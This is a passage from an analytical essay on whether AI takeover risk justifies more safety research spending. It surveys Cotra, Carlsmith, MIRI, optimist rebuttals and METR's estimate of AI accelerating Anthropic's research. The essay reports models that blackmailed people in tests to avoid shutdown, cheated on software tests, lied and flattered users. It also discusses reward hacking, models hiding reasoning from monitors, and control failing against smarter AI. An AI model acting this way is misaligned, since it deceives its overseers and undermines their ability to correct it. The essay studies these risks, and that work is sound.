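This difficulty largely disappears when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with it. Tarsney expects most agents that consistently pursue their goals to be tempted by such power, unless they already have good prospects without it or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. The thesis therefore predicts most about a system that could plausibly defeat humanity, and little about one that has to live among many rivals of similar strength. Alex is in the first situation because Cotra assumes that developers race forward.

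### Can anyone count the possible goals?

Some arguments for a high baseline risk are counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes these as arguments that an X is more likely than a Y if there are many more Xs and nothing favours the Ys. In the AI case, the Xs are goals that would be bad for humanity, and the Ys are the few goals that would let humanity survive.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning because it would also imply that neural networks can't learn. Of all the networks that fit a set of training examples, far more would fail on new examples than would succeed, but trained networks usually succeed. Training doesn't pick a network at random, so counting the possibilities is little help in predicting which one it will find.

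Defenders of the counting argument reply that engineers needed years to find training methods that generalise well, and that no comparable methods exist yet for shaping an AI's goals. That may be true, but this reply depends on a claim about what training favours rather than on counting.

The criticism only partly weakens Cotra's argument. Her claim that training rewards flattery relies on comparing scores, not on counting possible goals. Her reply about benevolent goals is more vulnerable to the criticism, because it treats a wish to help people as one of many goals that would have scored equally well. Developers try to encourage that wish, so training may be much more likely to produce it than the others.

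### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated the risk by dividing the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and giving each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at important tasks such as research or strategy | 65% |
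| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022, a year after publishing the draft, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but did not say in his note which premises had changed. He warned that the numbers were unstable. Low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%.

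Splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look less likely than it is, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with three premises, which also came to about 5%. This is a weak check because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones. He also acknowledged a bias in the other direction, because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He and Cotra both worked for the largest funder of AI safety research.

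Carlsmith's 5% estimate already allows for research progress, regulation and lessons from smaller accidents, so it isn't the risk if nobody works on safety. These factors lower his probabilities for several of the later premises. The estimate also includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070. For someone who regards the first two premises as settled, both probabilities become 100% and the total rises to 9.9%. Without any dedicated safety work, the figure would presumably be higher still, though his numbers don't show by how much.

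### MIRI's view that more research would not be enough

MIRI is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

One argument is that developers train AI systems without understanding what results, and that training shapes a system's behaviour without reliably giving it the goals developers intend. Human feedback stops working once a system proposes plans that its raters can't understand. Developers also can't learn from their mistakes in the usual way, because a system that can take over may behave differently from one that can't, and the first serious failure could kill everyone.

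The case for such confidence is weaker than the case for concern. MIRI makes a counting argument, comparing humanity's prospects to a lottery in which most tickets lose. It also relies on the analogy with evolution, but evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can inspect a model, change its training and start again. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, argues that their similar prediction of alien goals isn't based on evidence.

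The point about the first serious failure is harder to dismiss. Unlike a bridge, a capable AI might behave better because someone is inspecting it. A difference between test and use doesn't prove that alignment will fail, since engineers often test things in conditions that differ from actual use and the results usually carry over. How worrying this is depends partly on how fast AI improves. If systems about as capable as people exist for several years before much stronger ones, researchers will have time to study them and use them for safety work.

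MIRI accepts that the baseline risk is high but doesn't think more money alone would reduce it. Its leaders doubt that even a well-funded crash programme would find solutions that work, because too few experts can tell a good proposal from a fatal one and many people have incentives to oversell their own proposals. They think the work could take several generations of researchers and want governments to halt progress towards superhuman AI in the meantime. If they are right, more research funding would help only if governments also imposed that halt.

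### What a larger budget would change

Cotra is more hopeful. She doesn't think avoiding a takeover is inherently very hard, but she thinks it probably takes more than the basic measures. She mentions giving feedback on a model's internal computation as well as its behaviour, and using AI to help people supervise other AI. In 2022 there was no strong evidence that AI-assisted supervision could keep up with a model's abilities. Testing such ideas costs money, so this part of her argument does depend on how much people invest.

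Some of the reasons advanced AI could be dangerous would remain no matter how much was spent on safety research. An intelligent system could still have bad goals, and power would still be useful for achieving them. Competition could still push companies to race, although better evidence of danger might persuade some of them to slow down.

Magma could spend billions on a naive safety effort, such as better raters, more audits and filters for offensive language. It could then report that a large share of its spending goes to safety while doing little to stop rewarding its AI for deceiving people. Cotra's argument therefore shows a need for particular kinds of safety work, and a larger budget helps only to the extent that it pays for them.

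Training has also changed since Cotra wrote. Developers now rely more on rewards that a program can calculate, for example by checking a proof or running tests on code. A model can't earn these rewards by appealing to a human rater's false beliefs. But bad code can pass a set of tests, and a model can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Cotra expected developers to mix automated rewards with human ones, and noted that many researchers considered fully automated rewards the more dangerous kind. The change makes her story about raters less central, but training can still reward something other than what developers want.

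In her simplified story, Magma also trains Alex from scratch in one enormous run and releases it into a world that AI has hardly changed. Cotra thought gradual development was more likely, and companies have released a long series of increasingly capable models. This gives them many chances to find problems while the models are still too weak to do catastrophic damage. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so supervisors can read the reasoning as well as the answer. MIRI warns that penalising models for dangerous-looking thoughts may only teach them to hide those thoughts. Developers would then lose one of their best sources of warning.

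## Could AI become safe without a large safety budget?

Cotra's prediction of an AI takeover assumes that developers take only the obvious precautions. Optimists reply that these precautions may be enough. They argue that customers may refuse to buy unsafe systems, ordinary training may produce well-meaning AI, other institutions may contain any unsafe systems that remain, or safety may improve because AI becomes more capable. Some researchers also expect AI to do much of the safety research, so counting only human researchers would understate the effort.

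### Commercial incentives

A company that sells AI agents loses customers if the agents ignore instructions or delete files. The company therefore pays to fix such faults as part of ordinary product work, without calling it safety research. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* makes the general argument that companies that don't cater to their customers usually lose to companies that do. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race?* applies this argument to alignment, which he expects companies to solve because customers want safe systems.

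How safe AI could become without a large safety budget depends on whether safer methods help or hurt the companies that use them. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* contrasts an "alignment tax", the performance or money a company gives up to make a system safer, with an "alignment windfall", a safer method that also benefits the company in the short term. Companies will adopt windfalls without urging if they know about them.

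Commercial pressure corrects some faults. Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, noted in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had become bad enough to force developers to withdraw models. But the developers had already released those models, and many users enjoy flattery. Like the rater in Cotra's story, a customer can reward only what looks good.

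Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in a billion tasks. A customer who runs a million tasks a year has a 0.1% chance of encountering the fault and would pay little extra to remove it. But if all customers together run a trillion tasks a year, the fault occurs about a thousand times.

The incentive is weakest when the harm falls on other people. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, mostly to people who never bought it. The expected damage is $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, and its owners have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

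One reader defended a stronger version of Aschenbrenner's argument, in which governments, public pressure and industry standards make it nearly impossible to release a powerful unaligned model. These restrictions would protect outsiders, but only if somebody could detect the misalignment and the authorities acted in time. They also wouldn't apply to models that a company keeps for its own research, and Cotra's imaginary company gets into trouble largely by using its model that way.

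### Alignment from ordinary training

Market pressure gives companies a reason to align their systems, but they also need a method. Other optimists think the usual training methods already produce aligned systems. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes one way this could happen.

A network that learns to predict text or images picks up concepts that help it predict. Researchers have found networks in which a single neuron, or a simple pattern across a few, responds to trees. Wentworth calls "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far from the tree and discards the rest, such as the position of every molecule. If human values are a similar abstraction, a good predictor will contain a concept of them before anyone trains it to be helpful. Human feedback then only has to direct the model to that concept, and even rough feedback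 might be enough.

The feedback must be good enough to point to human values, but too rough for the system to work out exactly how the raters judge and learn to please them instead, as Cotra's Alex does. Wentworth wasn't sure that any feedback meets both conditions. He gave a 70% chance that predictive networks learn a simple concept of human values and, if they do, a 10% to 20% chance that training uses it. He put the chance that the whole route works at about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long run.

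Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were far more confident in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, excluding misuse, as Steven Byrnes reported in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*. Developers can adjust every connection in a network directly and run as many controlled experiments on it as they like, whereas parents and employers can influence people only from outside. Belrose and Pope also expect each controllable generation of AI to help control the next.

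Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, objected that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it and without the brain erasing it. He also expects future systems to keep learning while they work, so they will have changed since they were tested. Belrose answered that developers can include this learning in their tests, which helps if the changes show up before the test ends. The chain of generations works if each generation really is aligned, but a system that behaves well only while people can check its work would pass every test until its tasks became too hard to check.

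More recent optimists cite the behaviour of actual models. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that models have become better at following their developers' intentions even as training has intensified. He cites an experiment in which a simulated trading agent made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers. The rate of such trades fell to nearly zero when the agent's instructions strongly discouraged them and rose to nearly 100% when the instructions strongly encouraged them. He concludes that the agent had been guessing what its managers wanted. In another experiment, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave built a lie detector into a model's training and reduced its lying from 25% to 5%.

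Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, is also encouraged, reporting in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that simple measures work very well. In tests, Anthropic's models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. His colleagues added some training examples and prompts aimed at such behaviour, and the behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

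These results show that some safety work is cheap, but they don't show that AI would be safe without it. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector and Anthropic's extra training data both came from safety research. The closest thing to a test of ordinary training is how models behaved before such fixes. Leike recalls that several models from the early period of intensive reinforcement learning behaved worryingly badly, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3, which often lied.

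Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, gives the best reply to the optimists in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He agrees that current models are pretty well aligned, but he thinks developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, in which people can still read what a model did and recognise a fault. They will no longer be able to once models do work too complex for people to follow.

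Hubinger worries most about training AI on long projects, such as running a business for profit. Such training would reward acquiring resources and influence, and could produce a system with lasting goals of its own and a reason to hide them. At the start of 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20% to 25%, and in late 2025 he still considered it the most serious threat. Developers had done little of this training by then, so the good behaviour of their models was only weak evidence against the threat.

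Garriga-Alonso anticipates the objection that models are still too weak to attempt a takeover. He answers that they are also too weak to hide their plans, and that nobody has seen them plan a takeover in their written reasoning. This is evidence against current models being secretly hostile, but it is weaker evidence about systems that developers will train differently. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes a friendly Claude from a safe superintelligence.

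### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on what happens inside the model. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many steps lie between a new capability and its effects on society. Companies, regulators and users can intervene at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to remain true even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

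*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, lists what slows the adoption of AI at each stage. Developers have to turn a model into a reliable product, users have to learn how to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

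They also think people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. Auditors can test a system before and during use, monitors can alert people when it behaves oddly, and operators can give it only the permissions it needs. For example, they would rely mainly on spam filters, secure browsers and staff training to protect against fraudulent emails, because a model can't easily tell an honest marketing email from a fraudulent one.

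The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes both claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but one survey found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their hospital's involvement. The group cares most about adoption by AI developers, governments and armed forces. Developers face few barriers to using their own models, and could use them to build better ones.

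The survey of doctors is weaker evidence than it looks, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. People can quickly adopt AI for advice while remaining slow to let it act alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that improving a model doesn't remove obstacles outside it.

Events in 2026 nevertheless support the AI Futures Project's view of the developers. In January, Leike wrote that Claude was writing almost all of Anthropic's research code, which people had mostly written by hand a year earlier. In September, IT之家 reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D. Governments were moving quickly too. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, and in 2026 it sought access to Anthropic's best model for all lawful purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that hospitals and courts will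 adopt AI slowly, but the danger Cotra describes begins inside the developer, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it.

The AI Futures Project accepts that control measures such as audits and monitoring are useful while AI is close to human ability, and its own scenario relies on a mediocre control system to gain time. But it doubts that these measures would work against a much smarter AI. Ordinary computer security assumes that defenders know which programs they can trust and that attackers have limited resources. Intelligence agencies can't assume either, so they also check whether their own staff are loyal. The group thinks a superhuman AI would require the same care.

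Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Leike says people can still understand what the models produce, and audits should work as long as that is true. But he also says that Claude now does most of the reading of records of model behaviour, and some of the auditing. AI is taking over from people the job of controlling other AI, and the AI that does the checking has to be trustworthy. A company can therefore manage without alignment more easily in the system it monitors than in the monitor. Strict permissions avoid this problem, but they become less convenient as companies give AI longer and more varied jobs.

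### Safety as a by-product of capability

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and understands instructions better, so capability research might make AI safe without any spending on safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this is true of the benchmarks researchers use to measure safety.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine these results into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to rank lower on safety.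 The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted any correlation below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
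| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding power-seeking in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −46.1% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked capability. "Safetywashing" means presenting such gains in capability as progress in safety.

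The result partly supports the optimists. If a benchmark measures something that matters and scores rise with capability, developers will improve what it measures anyway, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on something else. A small safety budget would achieve more if it funded only work on problems that persist as models grow.

But some of the most dangerous problems persist. More capable models had more knowledge of ethics, but also more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, which is close to the behaviour Cotra predicts. Even greater reliability may not reduce total harm. If a model makes a tenth as many serious errors per task but people give it a hundred times as many tasks, the number of serious errors rises tenfold.

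The study also gives a reason to think developers spend less on safety than they report. A team that raises a model's TruthfulQA score by making the model more knowledgeable may report the cost as safety research, even though the money went toward improving capabilities.

The correlations are limited evidence of cause, because companies that train larger models may also do more safety training, which could make capability look more helpful than it is. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have changed their methods since. Later experience with jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, still fits the study's findings. Gleave said in November 2025 that testers could still find universal jailbreaks for leading models within a week, after more than a year of rapid progress in capability.

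In FAR.AI's research on jailbreaks, which Garriga-Alonso cites, larger models without explicit safety training weren't consistently harder to trick than smaller ones. Larger models that did get this training needed fewer examples to learn to resist. In this case, greater capability reduced the amount of safety training needed but didn't replace it.

### Safety research done by AI

More capable AI could also help by doing safety research. According to Leike, Claude can run standard experiments mostly by itself, write code and look for misbehaviour in other models. Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed the brainstorming interview that his team gives to job applicants. He thinks people only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. That system could then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

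Counts of human researchers therefore understate the safety research effort, but it is uncertain by how much. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager willing to give up 25% must think the tools raise each remaining person's output by at least a third, and one willing to give up 10% must think they raise it by at least 11%. These gains are substantial but far from enough to replace the staff, though Claude has improved since the poll.

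AI systems that do safety research still cost money, because they run on compute. A company that automates its safety research moves the expense from salaries to data centres, where safety competes with capability research for the same chips. Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its R&D compute should already include much of this work. If AI makes both safety and capability research ten times faster, safety research doesn't speed up relative to capability research.

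Leike worries most about "fuzzy" tasks that nobody can score reliably, such as judging which idea is worth pursuing. His team spent much of 2025 on such tasks and made little progress. He suggests AI could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

A reader of his essay pointed out that repetition may not catch mistakes that reviewers share. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time. Five reviewers who err independently would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases. Five copies of one model might all miss it in the same 20% of cases, and people would then see unanimous approval.

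Hubinger supports automating safety research but gives four reasons why people can't leave the hard problems to AI. Much of the work may still need people when those problems arrive. The automated researcher must be aligned, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. People who haven't worked on the problems won't know what to ask for or how to judge the results. And if AI developers are racing each other, the answers may come too late.

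### What would defeat premise 3?

Premise 3 is that only safety research will reduce the risk enough. This is false if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about control, because audits, permissions, laws and better computer security would then reduce it enough. These also cost money, but hospitals, banks and email providers would pay much of it, and nobody would record the spending as AI safety research. The defences would have to hold against systems far more capable than today's, including those that developers use only internally, and there is little evidence yet that they would.

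Commercial incentives, ordinary training and growing capability all operate without dedicated safety work. If they were enough to make AI safe, premise 2 would be false. If they solve part of the problem, they only weaken premise 3, because they leave less for safety research to do. The evidence that they solve part of it is good for faults that are easy to see and poor for faults that a system has a reason to hide.

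Automated research doesn't refute premise 3 either, since it is still safety research, but it makes the amount of research depend less on the number of people paid to do it. The cheap fixes Leike describes further weaken the link between research and spending. A company that spent a modest budget on hidden faults could be safer than one that spent heavily on problems its customers would have made it fix anyway.

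## Is the expectation of harm only speculation?

Critics who call the expectation of harm speculative may mean that nobody can test it, that nothing it predicts has happened, or that the probabilities people assign it have no sound basis. All three objections dispute premise 2, the claim that the baseline risk is high, but they need different replies.

### Can anyone test it?

In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI catastrophe unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the danger was close. A prediction of extinction is hard to test because nobody would survive to confirm it, and as long as it hasn't come true, believers can say AI isn't powerful enough yet.

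The usual reply is that extinction would be the last step in a chain of events, and that researchers can test many of the earlier steps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into separate premises. It compares, among others, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently.

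LeCun expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that works like a spam filter and is at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He adds that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that the most complex software ever written would have to run without a bug for a century or more while the AI modified itself, and that a fatal mistake would leave no second chance.

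The two men agree about what AI can do now, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a serious failure. Researchers can gather evidence on both questions by measuring how fast AI is improving and testing whether a defending AI stops an equally capable attacker, but they can't run an experiment on whether humanity recovers from a catastrophe.

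Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern across 209 conclusions about existential risk. About 40% of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, 19% present facts, and 11% values. The sample of podcast guests isn't representative, and language models classified the disagreements, but the result suggests that evidence could narrow most of the dispute.

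However, testing the early steps doesn't show that the last one would happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a typical path to catastrophe in which a harmful process has serious effects, these spread widely, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a disaster, and recovery fails. It argues that each transition needs its own evidence. Suppose a path has six steps, each with a probability of 50% given the ones before. The chance of completing it is 1.6%. If experiments showed that the first three steps were certain, the chance would rise to 12.5%, but the probabilities of the last three steps would still be guesses.

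Andreessen's complaint is therefore valid against the final steps of the argument, but not against the argument as a whole. He can also fairly ask people who expect harm to say in advance what result would lower their estimate.

### Has anything it predicts happened?

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares the case for catastrophe with the record up to November 2025. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, but El Louadi could find no example of an AI that kept improving itself without human help. He wrote that attempts had levelled off after one or two cycles and that human researchers had thought of every major advance. He also found no case of lethal misalignment. He classed both dangers as speculative and wanted governments to focus on harms they could observe, such as lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies.

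Sixty uneventful years are strong evidence against a theory only if the theory implied that something would probably have happened by now. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that AI will one day improve itself explosively. If the hypothesis implied a 90% chance of this happening by 2025, the fact that it hasn't happened should lower their confidence to 9%. If it implied only a 10% chance, because computers were too weak for most of the period, their confidence should fall only to 47%. Good was writing about machines that could design AI better than human engineers, and for most of those sixty years no machine came close to doing so.

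El Louadi's charts are weaker evidence than they seem. One shows AI improving along a smooth line with no sign of self-improvement, but he calculated the line from the growth of computing power, using a standard formula, so it could not have shown a speed-up caused by AI improving its own design. Another shows that research spending rose nearly fivefold while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6, but gains on any exam shrink as scores approach 100%.

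Better evidence came a year later from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement, based on a combined score from many benchmarks, showed a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old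 rate without that help.

El Louadi's claim that AI progress shows no acceleration is therefore out of date, at least for one leading developer. His narrower claim about self-improvement without human help still holds. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

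The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on those points. The redactions are weak evidence against LeCun's premise that advances spread quickly, since Anthropic evidently thinks some of its own have not spread.

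Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capability research. The company's estimate that safety research uses 6% of its R&D compute is therefore still based on its own measurements.

An intelligence explosion requires more than a doubling of speed, because each improvement has to bring about another that is at least as large. Suppose AI raises the speed of research from 1 to 2, and the faster research produces better AI, which adds another 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. The speed never exceeds 3. If each round adds at least as much as the one before, the speed has no such limit. A single year's estimate can't show which of these is happening. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI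 in 2027*, extrapolates to fully self-improving AI in perhaps less than a year, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks on which such a forecast depends.

Faster progress also does not show that the resulting systems would be dangerous. It leaves less time for safety research, which supports premise 4, but premise 2 also depends on what AI systems will try to do. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the same evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such thresholds partly answer Andreessen's question about how anyone would know that danger was close, but they are useful only if a company acts when its models cross one.

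Some observations, such as sycophancy, can't settle the dispute because both sides expect them. El Louadi regards sycophancy as evidence against the argument for catastrophe, since a model that flatters people is deferring to them. But Cotra's argument also predicts flattery. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers need situations where a deferential model and a calculating one would behave differently.

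### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They accept probabilities based on a record of past events, such as an insurer's data on car accidents, or on a precise model, such as the rules a poker player uses to calculate odds. AI catastrophe has no comparable record or model, so the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses, for example, were about 0.1% and about 40%.

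"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) proposes a separate category of "speculative risk" for dangers such as catastrophic misalignment, which it considers by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. A speculative risk is one that may turn out to be zero, and further research could settle whether it is. The paper's example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements resolved the question. The paper doesn't count nuclear war as speculative in this sense, because the probability of war mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation would do little to change it.

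The AI Futures Project took this as advice to neglect the category, although it acknowledged that Narayanan and Kapoor had not said so explicitly. It rejected the distinction, replying that forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Unknown facts, such as a government's secret plans, could also settle the question of nuclear war, much as measurements settled the asteroid's path.

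This reply shows that the difference is one of degree, as the group concedes. But the size of the difference matters, because a government can still plan around estimates that differ by a factor of 2.5. When they differ by a factor of several hundred, a policy that is sensible at one end of the range may be absurd at the other.

The asteroid example still does not justify setting speculative risks aside, because astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by looking more closely. If research can show whether catastrophic misalignment is a real possibility, that is a reason to fund the research, much of which would count as AI safety research.

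The AI Futures Project also objects that waiting for firm probabilities can be disastrous. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One expected a pandemic, based on how fast the virus had spread in Wuhan, while the other distrusted such extrapolations because the world rarely changes that quickly. The Project thinks officials should have acted on their best guess at the time, since certainty would have come too late.

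COVID is a single case, chosen because the alarm was justified. The group also mentions a false alarm, the panic over Halley's comet in 1910, but concludes only that people should weigh uncertain dangers with the best tools they have. That is sound advice, but the group doesn't say how often such alarms prove correct or how much people should give up to heed one. Epidemiologists could also draw on the record of earlier pandemics, while no such record exists for superhuman AI.

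### Who has to prove what?

People who expect AI to be safe are also making a forecast. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". In the same interview she says she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Nobody has observed a superintelligent system, so her expectation is as speculative as the claim she rejects. LeCun's claim about protective assistants is also a prediction.

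A critic can avoid this difficulty by making no forecast, but companies are building more powerful AI in the meantime. A government that lets them continue with the present level of safety work is in effect betting that this level is enough.

Both sides are speculating, but two unproved forecasts needn't be equally likely. Humanity has survived every technology so far, which favours the optimists. Pessimists answer that none of those technologies could make its own plans. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI has no useful comparison class, the good record of other inventions can't support much confidence in safety either.

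People often act against risks they can't prove. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk that AI will kall all eight billion people alive. If we value each life at $1 million, the programme is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 80,000. A government could approve it without knowing whether the true risk was 1% or 30%. A pause in AI development is harder to justify. If it cost $10 trillion in lost benefits and halved the risk, it would be worthwhile only at a risk above 0.25%.

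This reasoning supports spending on safety, but not the conclusion that people should expect harm. A risk of 1 in 80,000 would justify the programme, but nobody facing such a risk would say they expected AI to do harm. The calculation also assumes that the programme removes a tenth of the risk, which is a version of premise 3. And it would justify spending on any imagined disaster that was terrible enough, unless it were limited to disasters that people had some reason to take seriously. Evidence about the earlier steps can supply such a reason.

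Some critics of precaution think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. El Louadi believes it also helps large companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety. Swoboda and colleagues examined a similar argument and found no evidence that fear of extinction had caused the surge of investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. One member of Swoboda's group works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the group isn't disinterested. Still, politicians have limited time, and an unproved risk that takes up much of it can crowd out other problems even if nobody intends this.

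### Does expert opinion count as evidence?

When direct evidence is scarce, people often ask experts. An expert's opinion is good evidence if the expert knows things that others don't and has been right about similar questions before. AI researchers have at least some relevant knowledge that others lack, but nobody has a track record of being right about questions like human extinction.

The survey closest to the spending argument is *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university centres and Open Philanthropy, or who had recently left OpenAI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would fall drastically short of its potential value "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". He also asked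 how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

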